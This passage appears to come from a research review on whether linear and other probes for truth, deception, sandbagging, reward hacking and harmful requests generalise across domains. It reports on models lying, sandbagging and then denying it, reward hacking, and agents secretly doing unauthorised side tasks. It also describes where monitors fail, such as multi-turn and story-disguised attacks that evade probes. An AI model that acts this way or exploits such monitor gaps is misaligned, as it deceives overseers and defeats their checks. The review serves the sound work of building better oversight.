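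However, every lie followed a role-play prompt built on the same template, "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected the role-play prompt would also have scored 1.000 six times. Nyoma acknowledges this. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, as we'd expect if the probe were detecting something as superficial as the prompt's wording. Differences in prompt length may also have helped the probe. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length in another experiment, but that experiment tested a different measure of deception, based on how far the model's hidden states can be compressed, so it doesn't show whether prompt length affected the probe.

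The three subjects share a template, so they count as one domain when testing whether a probe depends on that template. Changing the subject can reveal that a probe relies on the names of countries, but not that it relies on the fiction game. A less extreme version of the problem appears in *How well do truth probes generalise?*, where 18 datasets from three earlier papers formed three clusters in the transfer matrix, one for each paper. Each paper had its own prompt format, so format probably explains some of the clustering.

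Nyoma suggests a stricter test: train a probe on role-play lies and test it on lies from a bluffing game in which the model makes up its own false answer. *Rift* also reports a roughly similar test. A probe trained on one family of models and applied to others, after a conversion that makes their activations comparable, had an average AUROC of 0.933. When the method of eliciting lies changed as well, the average was 0.821. This second result is better evidence of a shared deception signal than the six perfect scores, because the original template can't explain it. The two methods of eliciting lies may still share wording, and a classifier that uses only the prompts would show how much that matters.

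### The failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes passed the usual test of working on topics left out of training. They then tested the probes on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, depending on the layer, and accuracy on negated statements about companies was 43–56%. Five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%.

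When the training set included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They list several features that would have done equally well on the original datasets, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia".

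This conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The probes were neural networks with several layers, which can fit quirks of the training data more easily than linear probes can. They also read only the last nine of the model's 60 layers. Marks and Tegmark found much better transfer with linear probes, simpler statements and earlier layers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, which have little in common with number comparisons besides being true or false.

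The training data for that result contained both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, even to datasets structured quite differently. This makes sense if some features reverse between the two kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the largest model they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, which would also explain why probes transferred better in larger models.

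Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were only detecting probable text. The truth of a statement and the probability Llama-2-70B assigns to it correlate at 0.95 for the statements about Spanish vocabulary, but at −0.89 for the negated versions. Probes trained to recognise likely text worked on the plain statements but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. Since the truth probes often worked on both, they must have used something besides probability. They could still have been detecting whether a statement is widely believed, because all the statements were uncontroversial.

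### One direction for truth and one that flips

These results left open whether negated statements have a truth direction of their own. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, answered that two directions account for both kinds of statement. They model an activation as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements, and points the opposite way for negated ones.

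This formula shows how all three kinds of cell can arise. For affirmative statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-in-means probe learns the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the averages differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negations is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

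The probe works on negations if t_G is longer than t_P, performs at chance if they have equal length, and ranks negations in the wrong order if t_G is shorter. If the relative lengths change from layer to layer, that would explain why Poulis and colleagues' probes failed on negations in early layers and worked in the middle ones.

The same algebra may explain why Levinstein and Herrmann gained so little from adding negations. If a share q of the training statements is negated, the direction becomes t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P. Their training set had roughly 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, so q was about 0.03 and 93% of t_P would have remained. With equal numbers of each, t_P cancels out. This is only a rough explanation, since their probes weren't linear.

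Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions to Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 12, using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from six topics. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B. On topics left out of training, a classifier based on t_G was 93.9% accurate. Ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data was 94.5% accurate, so balancing the data was enough to classify statements on new topics this well without using t_G.

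The two classifiers differed more when the type of statement changed. On statements joined by "and" or "or", the classifier based on t_G was 75.1% accurate and logistic regression was 70.2% accurate. Bürger and colleagues also tested short role-plays, such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. The instructions gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, the t_G classifier was 95% accurate and logistic regression was 79% accurate. The sample is small, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand, but the change of domain is much larger than a change of topic.

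After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, and recommend balancing topics in the training data so that the general direction doesn't include those features.

### Training on more than forty datasets

Another response to failed transfer is to make the training data more varied. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82.3% accurate on held-out questions but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy on those eight.

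They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds of task: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences. For Llama-2-7B-chat, logistic regression reached 69.2% accuracy and the difference in means reached 70.5%. For Mistral-7B, the difference in means reached 77.1%. Training on more tasks generally raised accuracy, but using 800 examples per dataset instead of 10 made little difference.

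Liu and colleagues interpret this as support for a universal boundary between truth and falsehood. The result is fairly weak support for a single direction in the residual stream. Their probes read a combined vector of outputs from many attention heads (the units within the attention part of a layer). Probes on the residual stream were at least 3 points worse. GPT-4 also wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so those answers may share features that helped the probes. Even so, 70% accuracy on a two-way choice leaves many errors, and including the test datasets in training raised the accuracy of logistic regression to 79.1%.

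### The Truthfulness Spectrum study

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides of the dispute are partly right. They propose that a model has some directions that separate truth from falsehood in every domain, some that do so in only one domain, and others in between.

They built datasets for five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
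- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C");
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

The first four have about 1,200 statements each, written by a language model and filtered by hand. The researchers made the false versions in several ways, for example by adding "not" or changing a number, so the presence of "not" doesn't reveal the label.

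Two further datasets concern lying. For the one on sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with an introduction in which the user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched 8.5% of the time. The honest examples use the same question and user biography, but the user suggests the model's original answer.

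For expectation-inverted lies, the user asks the model to "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user then wants false statements, so the researchers labelled false statements honest and true ones lies. They also used three existing tests, in which models lied about insider trading, deliberately underperformed or lied in a role-play.

On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on one type of truth also worked on the other types. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. The researchers chose the layer and fitting method for good transfer among these five types, so these scores are slightly inflated. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

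In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Some reversal is unsurprising, because its training data labeled true statements as lies. But a probe that detected only literal truth would have scored near 0, so this one must also have learned something about the unusual prompt or about what the user wanted.

A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist, but that training on a single domain fails to find them.

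### Why the weighted cosine tracks transfer

Ying and colleagues compared each AUROC in the matrix with the similarity between the probe directions from the training and test domains. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variance in AUROC. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the test activations, accounted for 98%. Ordinary cosine does worse because the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions.

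The R² of 0.98 is useful for comparing probes, but it isn't evidence of anything specific to truth. Three of the four researchers later derived the link between this similarity and a probe's separation, and the derivation holds for any label. R² was at least 0.957 in all their simulations with artificial data. Researchers also can't use the similarity to predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because one of the two directions it compares comes from a probe trained on that domain's labels. If they had those labels, they could calculate the AUROC directly.

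### Two ways of erasing a signal

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately. They used two erasure methods to remove some of the truth information from the activations, then examined what was left.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, and trains another probe on the result. If w is the probe direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

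h′ = h − (w·h)w

Repeating this gives a series of perpendicular directions. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes all the linear information about a label in one step, while changing the activations as little as possible. Afterwards, the classes have the same average activation, and no linear probe can predict the label better than chance.

INLP can find several directions even where there is only one signal, so the number of directions it extracts is not a reliable count of separate truth features. In the two-dimensional example used to explain LDA, the classes differ only on x₁, and x₂ is useful because it measures the noise. The LDA direction is (1, −0.8). After INLP removes it, only the direction (0.8, 1) is left. The class averages still differ by 0.8 along that direction, and the standard deviation within each class is 1.71, so a new probe has an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the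 difference in means, (1, 0), would have left no signal for a new probe to find.

In their first erasure experiment, Ying and colleagues applied INLP to all domains together and extracted five directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later ones also worked across domains. They removed these five, then removed further directions shared by groups of domains (the paper is inconsistent about how many), and finally ran INLP on each domain separately. Most of the directions from this last stage were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

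The researchers call these last ones domain-specific truth directions. But a confound in one dataset would also produce a direction that predicts the label only in that dataset. Bürger and colleagues more cautiously describe what was left over in their own results as topic-specific features that correlate with truth, and that description seems to fit this result equally well.

In the other experiment, the researchers used LEACE to erase the signal for one type of truth, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while the others still worked almost perfectly in their own domains. But those probes transferred less consistently, and one might still work on some domains but fail completely on others. The pattern depended on which type the researchers had erased. Ying and colleagues fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to these results, in which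 most of the signal lay in subspaces shared by three to six domains.

The uneven transfer is the most interesting result. It is less surprising that the other domains remained separable, because LEACE has to remove only one direction out of 8,192 for a binary label.

### Base models, chat models and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which were trained only to predict text. Probes trained on factual types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods, and that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic.

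The difference in transfer appeared in all three sizes of Llama tested. In two Qwen models, it appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so it depends partly on how the probe is fitted. The link to sycophantic behaviour is a conjecture, since nobody changed the representation to see whether the behaviour would change.

They did intervene in another experiment, adding various truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which decreases the ratio by about 7%.

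Specific directions therefore steered better than the general one, but both effects are small. The result may only mean that factual directions work best on factual questions. Most of the specific directions came from factual datasets, which resemble the test questions, and the sycophancy direction, which is equally specific, did even more harm than the general one. Still, the result suggests that some specific directions capture more than confounds, because a direction that only reflected a dataset's phrasing would be unlikely to help the model choose correct answers.

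### What follows from failed and successful transfer

Two domains can share a direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. In Bürger and colleagues' model, a probe trained on affirmative statements can be completely wrong about negated ones even though the general truth direction, t_G, works for both. The probe learns whatever separates its training examples, so it can't distinguish the general signal from the domain-specific one if the two coincide in those examples. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that their probes had not isolated truth, but not that the language model has no representation of it.

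The opposite inference, from a successful joint probe to a general direction, is weaker than it looks. Suppose nine domains each have their own truth direction, all at right angles, and share nothing. Let s₁ to s₉ be the differences between the true and false averages. A joint probe can use the sum

w = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉

In the first domain, the gap between the average scores is w·s₁ = ‖s₁‖², because the other eight terms are zero. The probe therefore works in that domain and, by the same reasoning, in the other eight. However, its scores are noisier than a specialised probe's. If the nine differences have the same length and the noise is equal in all directions, the joint probe separates the classes by a third as many standard deviations as a specialised probe. For example, if each specialised probe separates its classes by 6 standard deviations, the joint probe separates them by 2, which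 gives an AUROC of 0.92.

Ying and colleagues mention this possibility as one explanation for why the general direction didn't steer the model well. They define a truth direction only by what it can predict, so the sum of nine unrelated directions counts as a general truth direction. Most readers would probably take that phrase to mean that the model represents truth the same way in every domain, which joint training doesn't establish.

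A useful control would be to swap the labels "true" and "false" in half of the domains and retrain the joint probe. If it still succeeds, the original success can't be evidence of a common representation of truth. The expectation-inverted dataset is close to such a swap because it labels true statements as lies, and the joint probe performed well on it. Perhaps the probe detects the model's representation of whether a statement is honest in context. Or it may have combined a truth signal with a separate signal for this unusual prompt. The joint score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

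Leaving out a whole domain is a better test, because a shared direction should still work in a tenth domain, while the sum of nine unrelated directions would perform at chance there. The evidence for a common signal is good for plain factual statements. Bürger and colleagues measured about 94% accuracy on new topics, and Ying and colleagues found transfer between quite different types of truth. The evidence is weaker for new kinds of task, where Liu and colleagues measured about 70% accuracy, and nearly absent for sycophantic lies. The joint probe detected sycophantic lies after training on examples of them, so we can infer little from its success about kinds of lies that nobody has collected yet.

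### Emotion vectors borrowed from another dataset

Emotions are a useful comparison because their labels are usually easier to define than deception. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, extracted a direction for each of six emotions from several datasets, including tweets, dialogues, event descriptions and scenarios written by a language model. For each emotion, they paired examples that expressed it with examples that expressed another. They counted a pair as correct if the example with the target emotion scored higher along the direction, so they needed no threshold.

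They then replaced each dataset's own directions with those from the model-written scenarios. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy went from 92% to 95% for fear in the event descriptions, and from 92.7% to 92.1% for sadness in dialogues. Across 46 comparisons in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, accuracy never fell by more than 3.5 percentage points and often rose. The model-written scenarios express emotions very clearly, which may have given cleaner directions. However, each figure is for the best layer, so the two directions in a comparison often come from different layers.

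The directions themselves were dissimilar in the early layers, sometimes even opposite in Gemma, and became similar only in the middle and later layers. All the examples used a similar prompt that asked the model to infer the emotion. Unlike the fiction game in *Rift*, this prompt can't reveal the label, because it is the same for every emotion. But it could lead the model to prepare the name of the emotion as its next word, and the directions in the later layers may be so similar because they reflect that word. Repeating the swap with a prompt that doesn't ask about emotions would help show whether the directions represent the emotion itself or only the upcoming word.

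## Training probes that carry over to new kinds of behaviour

Deception covers more varied behaviour than emotions, which seem to look much the same in tweets and dialogues. A probe trained on one kind of deception can rank examples of another kind below honest ones. Logistic regression probes trained on role-play lies had AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance can't explain the reversed ranking.

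The data were the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging answers that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released, all written by Llama-3.3-70B. On held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, the probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on datasets they weren't trained on, they averaged 0.468. The drop may be partly due to format, since the role-play answers are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple-choice. Probes trained on sandbagging itself scored at least 0.99 even in the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a superficial feature reveals the label.

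### Why a reversed score is not yet a detector

Multiplying every score by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.157 into 0.843, but this requires knowing that the ranking is reversed. At an AUROC of 0.2, comparing one honest and one deceptive example reveals the reversal 80% of the time, and a majority vote over nine separate pairs reveals it 98% of the time. However, these few labelled examples have to come from the new behaviour, and a monitor is meant to catch behaviour before anyone has collected examples of it.

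Flipping the sign would also break the probe on role-play, where it worked. Monitoring for both behaviours would require identifying which one was present before interpreting the score.

If researchers know what causes a reversal, they can correct for it without labels. For example, they could flip a truth probe's score whenever a statement contains "not". Nobody has found such a rule for sandbagging, and the reversal doesn't always appear. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B, and got an AUROC of 0.606. Their probe read layer 15 of 32, near the middle of the model, while the probe that scored 0.157 on the same model read a layer about 27.5% of the way through. The choice of layer is a plausible explanation for the gap, because Poulis and colleagues'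 reversal on negated statements also disappeared in the middle layers, but the two experiments may differ in other ways.

Researchers have tried several remedies for failures like this. As with joint training on several types of truth, when a remedy works, the probe may have found a shared feature, or it may only have learned many separate cues, one of which fits the new behaviour. Either would help a monitor, but only a shared feature gives much reason to expect the probe to work on behaviour for which nobody has collected examples.

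### Balancing the labels

One remedy is to remove the shortcuts that work only in the training data. Bhandari and colleagues did this with the labels described earlier, training the probe to predict whether an appended "True" or "False" correctly describes the model's answer. They trained neural network probes on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others, HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For comparison, they trained similar networks the usual way, to predict from the end of the answer whether it was correct. The table shows the AUROCs.

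| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Usual | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Usual | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Usual | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

In Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels did better on the training benchmark and worse on both new ones, as we'd expect if they relied on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of probe perform different tasks and read different tokens. Bhandari and colleagues list training both at the same token as future work.

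Balancing also doesn't remove every shortcut for a neural network. Suppose short answers are correct 70% of the time and long ones 30%. A network could predict that the word fits whenever "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and be right 70% of the time without any information about correctness. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may combine features in this way.

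The linear probes, which can't do this, are better evidence of a shared correctness signal. LDA scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA, modest scores but significantly above chance in all three models.

PopQA has its own confound, because the models often ask what an ambiguous name refers to and the automatic labelling counts this as a wrong answer. This may help explain why the difference in means, which was nearly useless on TriviaQA in Qwen (0.541 on validation data), scored 0.672 on PopQA, higher than any other probe. All three benchmarks consist of short factual questions, so the study provides little evidence about new kinds of behaviour.

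### Keeping only some of the directions

The training data may contain the right signal, but the probe gives too much weight to the wrong one. Yoo and Skapars tested this by computing the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations and checking whether a probe restricted to some of them would transfer better.

The targets were sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets, called Report and Confirm. A role-play probe with access to the full activations scored 0.606 on sandbagging, 0.706 on Report and 0.874 on Confirm. Probes trained on each target, using the same 100 components, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The components therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe weighted them badly.

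To find out how well the probes could transfer, Yoo and Skapars built a subset of components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the score on the target. They still fitted the probe's weights to role-play alone. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components, and the probes scored 0.832 on sandbagging and 0.929 on Report. Because the search used labelled target examples, it shows what transfer is possible but can't be used for unseen behaviour.

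Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without target data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, and described the contrast between them. A language model judge then rated from 1 to 10 how well that contrast should carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

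A role-play probe restricted to these 19 components scored 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the one from the search. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed only 25% of the gap. It beat probes using the 19 components with the most variance or the 81 components that the judge did not select, which suggests that the selection was useful.

It is less clear that the components form a shared deception feature. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full target dataset, it selected 13 components for Report, 7 for Confirm and 14 for sandbagging, with five components selected for more than one target. If three sets of these sizes were chosen at random, about 3.5 components would appear in more than one set, so the overlap is hardly more than we'd expect from chance. This doesn't rule out a shared feature, because several subsets may work about equally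 well and the search returns only one.

Three of the five common components were among the judge's 19. A random choice of 19 would include at least three of them about 5% of the time, so the overlap is at best weak evidence. Yoo and Skapars didn't remove the components from the running model to see whether its behaviour changed, so their descriptions of what each one encodes are also tentative.

### Varying the kind of deception

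Another approach is to vary the training examples more, such as with new facts, new wording or new reasons to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured which of these matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B using the same kind of honest and dishonest instruction pairs as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and varied the instructions, sets of facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens.

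The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores. The set of facts accounted for only 2.5%, so collecting lies about more topics would have changed little. The choice of tokens accounted for 0.6% and the layer for 2.7%, though the study probably understates the layer's effect because the researchers compared only three layers in Gemma. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for a similar share, 71.0%.

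Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Probes trained with the usual instruction to act as a deceptive person averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On sandbagging, AUROC rose from 0.518 to 0.657 with an instruction about concealment.

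The last average is inflated because the researchers picked each winner using its score on the test data. But luck doesn't fully explain the winners' scores. When the researchers picked a winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice.

A monitor has to use a probe chosen in advance. To test whether knowing the type of deception helps with that choice, Natarajan and colleagues had a language model generate examples of each of 16 types. The probe designed for a type beat the usual probe for 12 of the 16, and was among the best three for 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but another probe often works better than the one designed for it.

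They conclude that organisations should train probes for the specific deception they are worried about and stop looking for a universal detector. Their results also contain evidence of a signal shared across types of deception. Several probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery regardless of which instruction they were trained on. The scores of six probes, including those for white lies, tricks and forgery, correlated at 0.84 or more, though these correlations pool all ten datasets and both labels, which may have inflated them.

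### More data, larger probes and a follow-up question

Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for one detector that works broadly. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they call families. Half the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. In about three quarters of the dataset, the user follows an answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". The original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and whether "Yes" is a lie depends on whether the original answer was true.

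They compared four kinds of probe, all reading the same six layers. The simplest averages linear probes, one from each layer. The second averages small neural networks instead. The third, the covariance probe, also uses how activations vary together across tokens. The fourth is a small transformer, with roughly 7 to 8 million parameters, that reads all six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange together.

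In the main test, AI agents had an ordinary task, such as paying back friends after a holiday. In half of the episodes, the system prompt also gave the agent a hidden side task, such as an unauthorised bank transfer. After each step, the researchers inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored each step by the difference between the probe's output for the reply "No" and its output for "Yes".

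The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's visible actions. The difference was larger at a low false-alarm rate. With a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps on the largest Qwen model, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

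The text monitors couldn't see the instruction to carry out the side task, but these probes could read activations influenced by it. The test partly controls for this by counting steps as innocent until the side task begins. On the largest Qwen model, a probe that detected only the instruction would score about 0.83, because it couldn't separate earlier from later steps in the same episode. Most probes on the largest models scored above 0.90. But every step after the side task begins counts as suspicious, so a probe could still raise its score by combining the instruction with how long the episode has been running.

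On every larger model except Kimi K3, the four probe designs scored within 0.05 of each other, so the more complex probes helped little. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe and the transformer scored 0.98, the neural networks 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89.

More varied data also helped surprisingly little. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on the largest Qwen model, varying the number of families and the number of transcripts separately. With about 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, using more than one family clearly helped some probes, by up to 0.049. Adding transcripts raised the score for every kind of probe, and the gains continued up to the full dataset.

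Variety may still matter in general. Nineteen of the 28 families use follow-up questions, so the probe may learn much the same thing from all of them. The families might add more if they differed in the way Natarajan and colleagues' instructions did.

The follow-up question may also explain why the probes transfer so well. An unauthorised bank transfer and a wrong answer to a trivia question have little in common, but both transcripts end with the assistant falsely denying that it did anything wrong, so the probe only has to recognise the denial. This shared feature would be useful, but it would represent false statements about one's own conduct rather than sabotage itself.

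If this is right, measuring how likely the model is to admit the behaviour should also work, and sometimes it does. In eight models trained to hide a goal, the difference between the log-probabilities of admitting and denying dishonesty had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the transformer probe. But on the agents' side tasks, the best probe caught more suspicious steps than this self-report did.

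Sandbagging was hard to detect here too. One of the eight models gives wrong answers to maths questions in English and correct ones in Spanish, and then denies underperforming. The transformer probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal until it sees an example, in which case its denials without one weren't lies. The higher score supports this explanation, but a false denial would also be easier to detect once the text contained evidence against it.

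### One signal for reward hacking, or several

A model is reward hacking when it scores well on a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the tests that check its code. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of their attempts. The count includes everything from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorised solution.

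The signal is a difference-in-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the model's reasoning. Because hacking is so common here, the false-alarm rate matters a lot when judging these results. If 96% of attempts involve a hack, a monitor that flags every attempt is right 96% of the time.

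Goodfire argues that the direction represents a real concept, based on the internet texts that score highest along it. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test without being fast in ordinary use. Another describes an AI system that secretly stored information in an image so it could reconstruct the original later. Neither text resembles the synthetic code, so the direction probably isn't just detecting a coding style.

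These examples don't show that all reward hacking shares one signal, because the difference in means always returns a single direction, however many features contribute to it. The texts are also about cheating, whereas a monitor has to detect a model that is cheating. A direction that represents the topic of cheating would score highly in both cases, but it would also raise a false alarm when an honest model warned about a flawed test. Good controls would be honest discussions of cheating, and hacks that the model's text never mentions.

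Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares detectors for sycophancy, for answers padded because the reward favours length, and for gaming of coding tasks. Detectors transferred between sycophancy and padding with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. AUROCs for transfer to or from coding were only 0.55 to 0.62, and coding activations formed a separate cluster.

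The behaviour generalised more easily than the detectors did. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training didn't reward sycophancy. A general tendency to exploit rewards therefore doesn't necessarily produce a shared signal that one detector can pick up.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), however, steering methods derived from coding agents also reduced reward hacking in ordinary language tasks. Different behaviours may share a direction that affects them even if they differ in ways that confuse a detector.

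A monitor may also have to keep working as the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any model-written examples of reward hacking. The monitor describes the model's changing activations with a small number of variables. After reinforcement learning had made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor could detect and locate it in the later version. This suggests that the relevant representation survived the training, at least within one model and one kind of task.

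### Inputs of a different length and shape

A probe may fail when the same behaviour occurs in a different kind of input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, then tested them on prompts that often approached a million tokens. Each long attack was a short request for help with a cyberattack, placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The table shows, for some of the probes, the percentage of attacks they missed and the percentage of harmless long prompts they flagged. In the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised a harmful request as part of a story.

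| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
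| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The two linear probes were trained identically and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Averaging the scores dilutes the signal from a short attack, while taking the highest moving average preserves it. Switching to the highest moving average reduced missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. False alarms also rose, but the probe still flagged far more attacks than harmless prompts. The direction learned from short prompts therefore still carried information about attacks in very long ones. This is good evidence for a shared signal, because the improvement didn't come from any new training data.

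Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of a million tokens would trigger a false alarm 63% of the time. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 attention heads, flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

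The probe selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average of token scores within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a false alarm usually requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly. It did nearly as well on long prompts as a probe trained directly on them, although training on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

It did not handle the other changes in input reliably. It missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included attacks of that kind, and 42.5% of rewritten attacks. The linear probe that used the highest moving average missed fewer of both, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalize broadly.

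The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and become openly malicious over several turns. If no ten-token window reveals the user's aim on its own, a probe that relies on the highest-scoring window can't detect it. The probe would then have to find a representation of the aim across the whole conversation, and the results for long prompts don't show whether the model forms one.

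## Testing a signal across layers

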